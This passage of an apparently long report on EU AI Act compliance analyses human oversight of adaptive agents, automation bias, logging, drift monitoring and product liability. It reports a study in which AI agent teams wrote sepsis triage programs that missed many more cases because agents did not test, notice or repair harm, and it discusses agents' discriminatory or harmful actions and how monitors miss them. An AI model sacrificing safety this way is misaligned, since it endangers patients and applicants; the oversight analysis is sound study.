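|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 12,000 | 400 | About 57 |
| The riskiest 3% | 360 | 12 | About 2 |

These are minimum figures, with no allowance for illness, holidays or breaks. They also depend heavily on each check taking two minutes. At five minutes per action, a reviewer can check 84 a day, and the agency needs 143 people to check everything or five to check the riskiest 3%.

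The smaller team stops fewer harmful actions, but the difference may be smaller than one would expect from the numbers. Suppose 120 of the day's actions would harm someone, and the risk-scoring software places 96 of them among the 360 it holds. Suppose reviewers also stop three-quarters of the harmful actions they see and wrongly block a tenth of the harmless ones. Two reviewers then stop 72 harmful actions and block 26 harmless ones. Fifty-seven reviewers, checking every action with the same accuracy, would stop 90 harmful actions and block almost 1,200 harmless ones, any of which might have given someone a shift they wanted.

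Full review would probably do worse, because 99 of every 100 actions would be harmless and reviewers would get used to approving them. Under the 3% rule, more than a quarter of the actions in the queue are harmful, so reviewers have a reason to stay alert. But the rule still lets 48 harmful actions through each day. Reviewers approve 24 of these by mistake and never see the other 24.

### What the other 97% requires

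The remaining 11,640 actions go ahead without approval, and the agency is as responsible for them as for the rest. It should start by setting fixed limits in the software. For example, these could prevent the agent from cancelling a shift less than 24 hours before it starts, changing anyone's pay or rejecting an applicant outright, however low the risk score. Where possible, the agency should also delay an action's effect or make it easy to undo, and give the workers a person to contact.

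The two reviewers can do 420 reviews a day and spend 360 of them on held actions. They can use the other 60 on a random sample of the actions that went through without being held, which adds up to 1,200 over 20 working days. If they find nothing harmful in that sample, and assuming they would recognise harm when they saw it, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.25% of the unheld actions are harmful, which could still mean up to 29 a day.

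Sampling is a poor safeguard against rare, serious harm. If one action a day causes serious harm and its score doesn't flag it, a daily sample of 60 actions will include such an action about once in 194 working days. The agency therefore has to identify the most harmful kinds of action in advance and either forbid them or always hold them for human review.

The risk score and the sample can both miss a small disadvantage spread over thousands of actions. If the agent offers older workers slightly fewer weekend shifts, each offer looks normal. A reviewer will see the difference only by comparing offers by age group over several weeks.

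The agency must also monitor the risk score, since an adaptive agent may develop new faults that the score does not detect. If the software always holds 3% of actions, it would hold only 360 even on a day with 600 dangerous ones. A fixed risk threshold would catch more of them, but the queue would be more than two reviewers could handle. The agency needs a rule for such days, and the safe one is that the agent waits until someone has reviewed the held actions.

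### Whether overseers correct errors

All these figures assume that reviewers stop three-quarters of the harmful actions they see. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that this may be optimistic, at least for discrimination. Their experiment tested 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023.

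They first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which represented job performance. They also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return, which represented repaying a loan. The researchers then trained simple models to predict who would do well, including a "fair" version that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" version that used both. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

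Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair system's recommendations and 477 saw the generic system's. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Neither system had much influence on individual choices. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice affected the overall outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair system removed that preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The discriminatory system led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

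Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, and the 55% figure supports this. But the distinction makes little difference to women who lost out, since a weak influence on many decisions was enough to change who got the job. The professionals' own preferences also mattered as much with AI as without it, so the system's bias added to theirs.

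The experiment is weak evidence on whether a reviewer would notice an error, such as an agent booking the wrong worker. The generic system predicted performance better than the fair one, and following either system would have earned most participants more money. A professional who rejected discriminatory advice was therefore giving up expected pay to be fair rather than spotting a mistake. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit, reasonably summarises the study as showing that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

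### Automation bias as a legal concept

Doubts about human oversight predate the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. He argued that the policies gave false reassurance and helped agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He thought an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

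Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, and to workload, training, working conditions and overseers' accountability for their decisions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between these causes and the duty, because the Act expressly obliges only the provider to address the bias.

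Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" training includes training on automation bias. This seems right, because someone who doesn't know the best-known way overseers fail can hardly be competent to oversee a system.

They also warn that providers may treat the duty as one of giving notice, perhaps by adding a line to the manual saying that people tend to trust machines too much. They argue that this is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider must check whether its measures work. The argument is convincing for the interface, which the provider can test before sale. It is weaker for the overseer's state of mind, since the article only requires the provider to enable awareness and a provider cannot keep a tired recruiter attentive.

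Automation bias would be difficult to prove because one bad approval could have many causes. A court would need to see a pattern, and would probably need an expert to interpret it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the expert could check time stamps for signs of inattention. If the temp agency's reviewers approve most actions within four seconds, but a proper check takes two minutes, the logs are fairly strong evidence of inattention.

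Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that sees a sign of unfairness when any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a company invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the process fails the test. It would pass if the company invited one more woman. The overseer may reasonably think the original selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure.

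Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a provider who focuses too narrowly on automation bias might design warnings that lead people to reject good advice, to the detriment of deployers and applicants. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment already ignored much of the advice they received. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias.

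### Whether training, time and authority help

In the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants who used the generic system followed it as often as others followed the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Of the participants, 44% had worked in their field for more than five years, and 55% often used decision-support systems. They were free to choose either applicant. A defender of Article 26(2) can argue that oversight fails when companies give the job to untrained people with too little time and no real power, and the experiment tests parts of that argument.

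Experience, freedom to decide and an explicit warning were therefore not enough. This result is evidence against treating a warning as sufficient under Article 14(4)(b). The warning may still have had some effect, because the experiment had no group that used the generic system without one.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Such guidance and feedback might have helped them. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, which limits what authority to override can achieve. For example, a recruiter with full power to override recommendations will rarely do so for the sake of fairness if her bonus depends on filling jobs quickly.

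The reply is therefore plausible if narrowed to the claim that specific guidance, feedback and suitable incentives may improve oversight where general experience does not. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend several of these measures, but their experiment did not test them or vary how much time people had.

A deployer can test its own reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting an oversight process after a dispute would probably cost too much. Testing in advance is cheaper if the reviews already take place on a screen. The temp agency could mix 400 invented cases into a month's queue, 200 in which the agent has made a known error and 200 in which it is right. If the reviewers catch 150 of the errors, their detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The 200 correct cases show how often the reviewers override good decisions.

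To test whether more time helps, the agency could allow reviewers four minutes for half of the faulty cases and two for the rest. With only 100 cases in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 12 percentage points, so one month of testing would reveal only a large improvement. The agency would then have to decide whether the improvement justifies the cost, since reviewing the 360 held actions at four minutes each takes four reviewers instead of two. The software must keep the invented cases from reaching real workers. In Germany, the works council also has a say, because the test uses technology to monitor employees' performance.

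### Responsibility in a team of agents

When a deployer uses several agents that divide the work, the overseer has to know whether any of them is checking the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

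Each team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers, all AI agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those of single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A deployer therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

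Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to repair it if they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the difference fell to four once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The explanation is uncertain partly because an AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts after learning how each run had ended. It had to quote evidence for every finding, but knowing the outcome may still have influenced it. On the news task, the behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

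Several remedies, including a group chat and having the agents review one another's work, did not work reliably. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the safety score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the project manager added 15 points, and the two together added 32. The lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models, while combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks.

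The researchers tested only Anthropic's models. Their safety lead was itself an AI agent, so naming one would not satisfy Article 26(2), but it could make the human overseer's job feasible. If the temp agency used a team of agents, one of them could test the combined result and alert a named person when something looked wrong. Naming a lead may not work as well among human reviewers, although the idea of diffused responsibility comes from research on human bystanders. That research is at least a reason not to write in a staff policy that "everyone is responsible for oversight".

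### The draft oversight standard

The future harmonised standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers many of these choices. DIN published the English draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. The standards bodies still have to deal with the comments and approve a final text, which the Commission must then cite in the Official Journal.

The draft's table of contents, available from DIN, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Holding the riskiest 3% of actions would probably count as alert-triggered intervention, and the monthly comparison of shortlist rates as retrospective review. Before choosing measures, a provider identifies risk scenarios and the time available to react. The draft has separate clauses on overload and on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real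 time, so it deals at least in part with agents that act faster than their overseers.

Other clauses deal with measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the risk that may remain. These clauses matter to the retailer because without them a vendor could meet a difficult requirement by writing "the recruiter must check" in the instructions. The draft also covers training material and tools for interpreting outputs, and sets requirements for functions to disregard, override or reverse an output and to move the system to a safe state.

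The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause could address much of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism if it requires tests with real overseers under realistic workloads. A vendor could use the draft's headings now as a checklist for its own oversight plan, though the wording is likely to change.

### How the standard is made

A private committee is therefore deciding what counts as adequate testing for automation bias. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the Commission should make the process open, with the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public.

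In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers who advise on the law but do not draft or vote. The committee's parent bodies report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it. Commission staff had earlier told the campaigners that they held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for.

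The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. She called this significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but did not decide whether the same applies to documents from the drafting process.

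Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparent procedures, but these do not bind the Commission, and the standards bodies are outside her jurisdiction. A retailer or trade union that wants to influence the final text on overload or automation bias has a better chance through the national committees, such as DIN's in Germany, which send delegates and comments to the European committee.

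## Keeping records that show what happened and when the system changed

The retailer can find out whether the CV gap harmed the rejected applicant only if someone saved the hiring agent as it was in August. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs, automatic records of events such as requests, errors and human interventions, but a company usually needs more than the log to run a decision again.

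### Who keeps what, and for how long

Article 12 is a duty about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the events must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. Other articles say who keeps the results:

| Article | Who | What they must keep or collect | For how long |
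|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
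| 72 | Provider | Data on the system's performance, to check whether it still complies | Throughout the system's lifetime |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs, and Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act mentions data protection law in particular. Six months is short for an adaptive system. A vendor that deletes logs as soon as the law allows will have deleted January's by the end of July, just before the August test finds a problem. It will still have the January test results, which are part of the technical documentation, but not the record of how the agent treated real applicants that month. Since the retention period must suit the system's purpose, there is a good argument for keeping an adaptive system's logs long enough to compare its later behaviour with its first months.

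The words "under its control" matter when the vendor runs the agent on its own servers. The retailer may then hold little more than the rankings it downloaded, and both companies may lack the records held by the underlying model's developer. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the vendor and the model developer is the natural place to specify which records each must keep. The retailer needs a similar clause in its contract with the vendor.

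A national authority can demand the logs a provider controls if it gives reasons for its request. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to keep data, but only for systems the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so the hiring agent is not among them.

Under Article 72, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website with the text of the Act, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning after release. A provider that stores every log but never compares the system's performance over time would therefore breach the article.

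The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for this plan and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them do not apply yet, so it probably has no practical effect until they do.

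### Two draft standards on logging

The Act does not list the events a hiring agent should log. Two draft standards, the European prEN 18229-1 and the international ISO/IEC 24970, will provide some of that detail. According to Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard contains the technical specification. The European standard refers to that specification, adapts it to the Act and adds an annex linking its own clauses to the Act's requirements. The presumption of conformity depends on this annex.

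Neither the international standard nor the European one was final in June 2026, when Leon Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the public comment stage. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry with a sample of the earlier international draft, gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970.

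The international draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into ordinary operation, such as a user's request; automated monitoring, such as suspected bias or model drift; and human oversight. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging costs money and can slow the system down. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which suits an agent whose risks change. The table of contents published by DIN also lists a table of traceability levels and a clause on events that may indicate a substantial modification.

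These drafts will probably help more with breakdowns than with a case like the rejected applicant's. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, describes what a log entry contains under the international draft. Most of it concerns errors, including error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The rest is time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. No such error occurred when the agent ranked a possibly good applicant 212th. The trigger for model drift also works only after another test has found the drift.

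### What it takes to run a decision again

*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from the appliedAI Institute, connects Article 12 to tools that software teams already use, such as a log of each run and version numbers for data sets. An AI agent requires more records, because its behaviour also depends on its memory and permissions.

| What to save | What it means for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
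| Model version and settings | The exact version of the underlying model and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words |
| Prompts | The vendor's standing instructions and the retailer's job description |
| Input | The applicant's file and the other 399 from that month, since a rank compares applicants |
| Memory | Every stored rating, with its date |
| Tools and their answers | The tools available that day and what each one returned, because a web page or database may have changed since |
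| Permissions and rules | The weights the recruiters chose, and whether the agent could send rejections itself |
| Human edits and approvals | Who moved an applicant up or down, who released the rejections, and when |

The vendor can save all of this, though usually not the model itself. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the vendor can record only the version's name, which becomes useless once the developer retires that version. The vendor should therefore negotiate access to old versions for at least as long as it keeps the logs. A vendor that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can keep a copy.

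Even with everything saved, one repeat run is not enough, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

Nannini and colleagues want fuller records of human decisions than the table lists. For every action the agent proposed, they want a record of the action, the level of oversight the software assigned to it, the notice the responsible person received, that person's decision and reasons, and the outcome. They argue that without these records, a provider can prove that it designed oversight but not that anyone exercised it.

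They are right about the proof, but written reasons take time. If the temp agency's reviewers spend 20 seconds explaining each of the 360 actions they check in a day, they use up the two hours they had left for random samples. A reviewer could instead choose a reason from a short menu and write a sentence only when she blocks an action. The Act does not expressly require reviewers to record their reasons.

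### Treating the running state as a version

Software companies number each release and keep the old ones. Nannini and colleagues propose doing the same with an agent's running state, including its memory, tools and rules, even when there is no new release. They argue that without such versions, a provider cannot tell drift from random variation.

Suppose the vendor submits a fictitious application in January and the agent shortlists it. In August the vendor submits the same application and the agent rejects it. The agent may have changed, but these two results are not enough to establish that. If the application always had a 44% chance of being shortlisted, two runs of an unchanged agent would disagree about half the time.

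If the vendor saved the agent in both months, it can run the application 200 times on each version. Repeated runs of one version show how much the result varies by chance. If the January version shortlists the application 88 times and the August version 18 times, the difference of 35 percentage points is far more than chance would produce. Without the saved versions, the vendor has only one result from each and can't repeat either.

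The hiring agent's memory changes with every rating, so monthly copies would not show the state it was in when the agent ranked someone on the 19th. The vendor can solve this cheaply by storing each rating with its date and never overwriting one, so that the software can rebuild the memory for any day. For a system that retrains its model, the vendor has to save a full copy of the model after each retraining.

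### How much data a limit on change needs

Most vendors will first look for drift in simpler figures, such as the share of applicants shortlisted. The retailer's overall share cannot drift, because its agent always shortlists 80 people. But suppose another customer, a logistics company, also receives 400 applications a month and has the agent shortlist everyone above a fixed score. In a large initial test, 30% of applicants scored above it.

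The monthly figure will vary even if the agent stays the same. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. If the vendor investigates only when the figure moves by more than three standard errors, or 6.9 points, an unchanged agent would cause a false alarm about once in 370 months.

If the agent drifts and its true rate falls to 25%, this five-point shift would normally stay within the monthly limit of 6.9 points, so it would set off the alarm in only about one month in five. Over a quarter, with 1,200 applicants, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the limit to 4.0, so the shift would set off the alarm in about four quarters out of five. By the end of the first quarter, the agent would have rejected about 60 people whom it would previously have shortlisted.

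A limit on change can therefore be enforced only with enough data to detect a breach. If the vendor's change plan allows a shift of at most four points, the logistics company cannot enforce it using monthly figures, because the three-error limit for all applicants is 6.9 points. Changes are harder to detect in small groups. If 60 of the 400 applicants have a CV gap, the three-error limit for them is almost 18 points, and their shortlist rate could fall from 30% to 15% without an alarm. The baseline also needs enough data. If the initial 30% came from only 400 applications, the monthly limit for all applicants would rise from 6.9 to 9.7 points.

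The vendor can accept more false alarms by setting the limit at two standard errors, or 4.6 points. It would then catch the shift in more than half of all months and investigate an unchanged agent about once every two years. That is a good trade-off if an investigation means running a few tests on saved versions, but a poor one if it means suspending recruitment.

Fictitious applications work better, because the vendor can write as many as it needs. With 3,000 of them, the three-error limit is 2.5 points, and the test takes days instead of a quarter. Combining the figures of many customers is less useful, since each customer's recruiters give different ratings. The combined figures would show a fault in the shared model, but they could hide one retailer's penalty for CV gaps if fifty other customers were included.

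### Rath's simulations of drift

An agent can change in ways that a shortlist rate doesn't measure. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures into an "Agent Stability Index", where 1 means perfectly stable. The measures include whether the agents give similar answers to similar questions, use the same tools in the same order, agree with one another and need human correction. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath scores the system over windows of 50 interactions and counts it as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

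Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows, in which teams of agents prepared reports, analysed investments or checked compliance. The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. It fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. By 500 interactions, 53% of the financial systems had drifted, compared with 32% of those doing routine office automation. Drifting systems completed 51% of their tasks, against 87% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions.

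Nannini and colleagues overstate Rath's study by calling it empirical. Rath modelled the agents' behaviour, the correct answers and the passage of up to 18 months, so the drift may speed up only because of how the simulation works. The results are weak evidence of how quickly a real hiring agent would drift. The simulated agents are also based on GPT-4 and early Claude models, which are now several generations old.

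The index has weaknesses that better data would not fix. A rate of 30% measured on 20 interactions has a standard error of ten percentage points, so the baseline may be badly off before any drift begins. Averaging 12 measures can also hide a serious change in one of them. Human intervention, for example, counts for one-fifteenth of the index, so if it went from the best possible score to the worst while everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. None of the measures compares groups of people, so an agent could start rejecting everyone with a gap in their CV and still count as "stable".

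The list of measures is still useful. A vendor could use its own logs to track several of them separately, set a limit for each, and also track shortlist rates for different groups.

Rath also simulated three remedies, each on 50 workflows. Summarising and pruning the agents' memory reduced drift by 52%. Sending work to the more stable agents and resetting the others reduced it by 63%, and adding examples of early good behaviour to the prompt reduced it by 70%. Using all three reduced it by 82% and needed 23% more computing. These figures are hypothetical, like the others in the paper, but the remedies are easy to try. The vendor could add examples of sound January rankings to the hiring agent's prompt and see whether the gap between applicants narrows. It would have to record this like any other change to the system.

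### What logs cannot show

Mukherjee and Chang object that logs do not show how a system adapts internally, which is correct for a plain log. But an expert can also test a saved version of the system. How much that helps depends on which part of the system's behaviour nobody can trace.

The objection has little force when the **version** is in doubt, because the model, ratings and settings in use on 19 August are ordinary facts that a company could have recorded. The main risk is a change the vendor never hears about, such as an unannounced update by the model's developer. Running the same few hundred test cases every day would reveal a large change.

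To find the faulty component, the vendor can swap one part at a time. It can restore January's ratings in the August version and repeat the test with fictitious applications. If the shortlist rate for applicants with CV gaps returns from 12% to 20%, the fault depended on the later ratings. If restoring January's model instead also brings back the 20% rate, the new model and the new ratings caused the fault together, and neither company caused it alone. Matching log entries for real cases also requires all three companies to use the same identifier for each application.

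Mukherjee and Chang are right that logs do not contain the reason for a rank. Testing altered copies of the applicant's file, as described earlier, can show what affected her rank, but not how the model got from her CV to place 212.

The objection is strongest for the **contribution** of people and machine. The log may show that one recruiter rated 40 applicants with CV gaps as poor. The vendor can measure how her ratings affected the rejected applicant by removing them and running the month again. But the recruiter may have learned to distrust gaps from the agent's earlier rankings, and no file records where her opinion came from. A court can decide whether the ratings did harm without knowing this, but it may need to know it to decide whether she was at fault.

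The objection is also stronger for systems that retrain their models. The hiring agent's adaptation consists of ratings that anyone can read. In a retrained model, the feedback is spread across billions of parameters. An expert can compare the model before and after retraining but cannot point to where a particular rating ended up.

### Applicants' data

A complete record of August contains 400 people's CVs. The GDPR allows companies to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The Spanish data protection authority applied this rule to agents' memory in guidance it published in February 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the authority wants companies to separate memory by purpose and user, set strict retention periods and be able to erase a person's data.

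Nannini and colleagues conclude that data protection and the AI Act both point to a memory that is bounded, auditable and erasable. Auditability and erasability can conflict, because each erasure alters the version an auditor would want to run. If ten of the 80 shortlisted applicants have their data erased, someone who came 85th will make the shortlist in the repeat run, although nothing about the agent has changed. The erasures would hardly affect the result for the applicant in 212th place.

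The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure where it needs the data for legal claims. A complaint should therefore stop the deletion of that month's files, including those of competing applicants. If nobody complains before the deadline for claims, the retailer has little reason to keep the CVs. The vendor can keep its test results on fictitious applications for much longer, since they contain no real applicant's data. After deleting every real file, it can still use those results to prove how the agent changed between January and August.

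To check whether the agent has come to disadvantage disabled applicants, the vendor may need health data. The new Article 4a permits the use of such sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and requires the vendor to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The vendor should save the overall results before deleting the data, or it will lose its evidence that the bias existed and that the correction worked.

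### Recruiters' privacy

Logs that show whether oversight works also record how fast each recruiter works, how often she disagrees with the agent and when she takes a break, so an employer could easily use them to rank its staff. Article 26(7) obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which the workers will be "subject". This clearly protects the temp agency's workers, whose shifts the agent assigns, but less clearly protects recruiters who operate a system that ranks other people. Recruiters therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

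The retailer can replace recruiters' names in the log with codes and give the key to someone outside the recruiters' line of management, such as the data protection officer. Team averages are enough to show whether reviews are too quick. The retailer needs a name only when it investigates a particular decision, and it should agree with the works council in advance on when that may happen.

Recording less about recruiters can harm them. If the log shows that a recruiter approved a batch of rejections in four seconds, but not that the screen hid the low-ranked files or that 300 other cases were waiting, anyone who reads it later will blame her. She becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over. The log should therefore include what the screen showed her, how long the queue was and whether she had the power to stop the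 system.

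## Claiming compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive

Logs and saved versions matter most when someone injured by an AI system sues. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. The revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) replaces the 1985 rules with ones that cover software and help claimants who cannot explain how a product works. EU law has no separate liability regime for AI, and the Commission formally withdrew its proposal for one on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, 2026).

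A directive binds member states, and each must have an implementing law in force by 9 December 2026. Under Article 3, those laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except where the Directive leaves a choice.

### Software as a product, and the starting date

Article 4(1) of the Directive includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

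Information is not a product, so a mistake in an e-book gives no claim. A vendor might argue that an AI system's output is also only information. That argument is weak if the system sounds an alarm or sets a dose, because the recitals mention damage that software causes "through its execution". It is stronger if a chatbot gives someone bad health advice.

The revised Directive covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set this date. The original text had "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules continue only for products from before 9 December, so neither covered a product launched on that day.

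A system launched in 2025 normally stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030. But under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, which reaches the market when the modification is "actually made". This expressly includes modifications caused by an AI system's continuous learning. An older system that changes substantially through learning therefore probably comes under the new rules, but it is hard to say when. Monthly tests would let the vendor date the change to within a few weeks. Without them, the vendor may be unable to date it at all. The ten-year period after which claims expire under Article 17 also restarts on that date.

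### Who is liable

The manufacturer is the first party liable under Article 8. "Manufacturer" includes a company that commissions a product and sells it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that whoever sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable as its manufacturer. The term also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, such as a hospital that writes its own triage software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. A distributor is liable only if none of these parties can be found in the EU and the distributor fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

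If a vendor builds another company's model into its product and the model is defective, both companies are liable, and the injured person can recover full compensation from either. She doesn't need to know whether the fault lay in the model or in the vendor's own code. This largely solves the problem of tracing the faulty component, as long as the components belong to one product.

The revised Directive does not solve the problem of untraceable outputs where a customer has connected several products. The vendor is liable for a connected component only if the connection was within its control, which under Article 4(5) means that it made, authorised or consented to the connection. According to the recitals, a vendor does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands.

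A deployer is not liable just because it uses the system, but under Article 8(2) anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is liable as its manufacturer. Article 4(18) takes the test for a substantial modification from product safety law, which for a high-risk system should mean Article 3(23) of the AI Act. Where safety law sets no threshold, the Directive applies a test much like the one in the *Blue Guide*.

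It is not quite certain that a hospital puts a system into service when it modifies the system and keeps using it. Article 4(9) limits that term to products that were not on the market before their first use. Under the recitals, however, a modified product counts as new, which suggests that the hospital does put it into service.

The modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This is feasible for someone who replaces a car's brakes, but hard for a hospital that has retrained a model, because retraining can alter all of the model's parameters. When the defect's cause cannot be traced, this burden of proof puts the defendant at a disadvantage.

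### The damage that counts

Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage, and only people can claim it, not companies:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, a report for the Paris Bar, notes that the Directive also abolishes the minimum amount for property claims, which was €500 in France. Someone who has suffered a listed kind of damage can recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

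The Directive does not cover money lost without any such damage. ActuIA's example is a customer who gives an AI agent their bank login details. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that the customer would bear any losses. The Directive would not shift those losses to the company that sold the agent.

### When an adaptive system is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and, under Article 7(2)(c), the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release.

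The directive's article on defectiveness, which binds the member states, makes a product's ability to learn only one factor among several. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Read alone, the recitals would make any unexpected behaviour that causes harm a defect. The better reading is that a manufacturer must design the learning so that it does not become dangerous, and cannot excuse a failure by saying that it never intended the result.

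Suppose a patient monitor gradually becomes less sensitive because it learns from nurses dismissing its alarms. An expert can compare the monitor with its original version and find that it now misses more emergencies. The court does not have to establish which nurse's dismissals caused the change, or why the model generalised from them.

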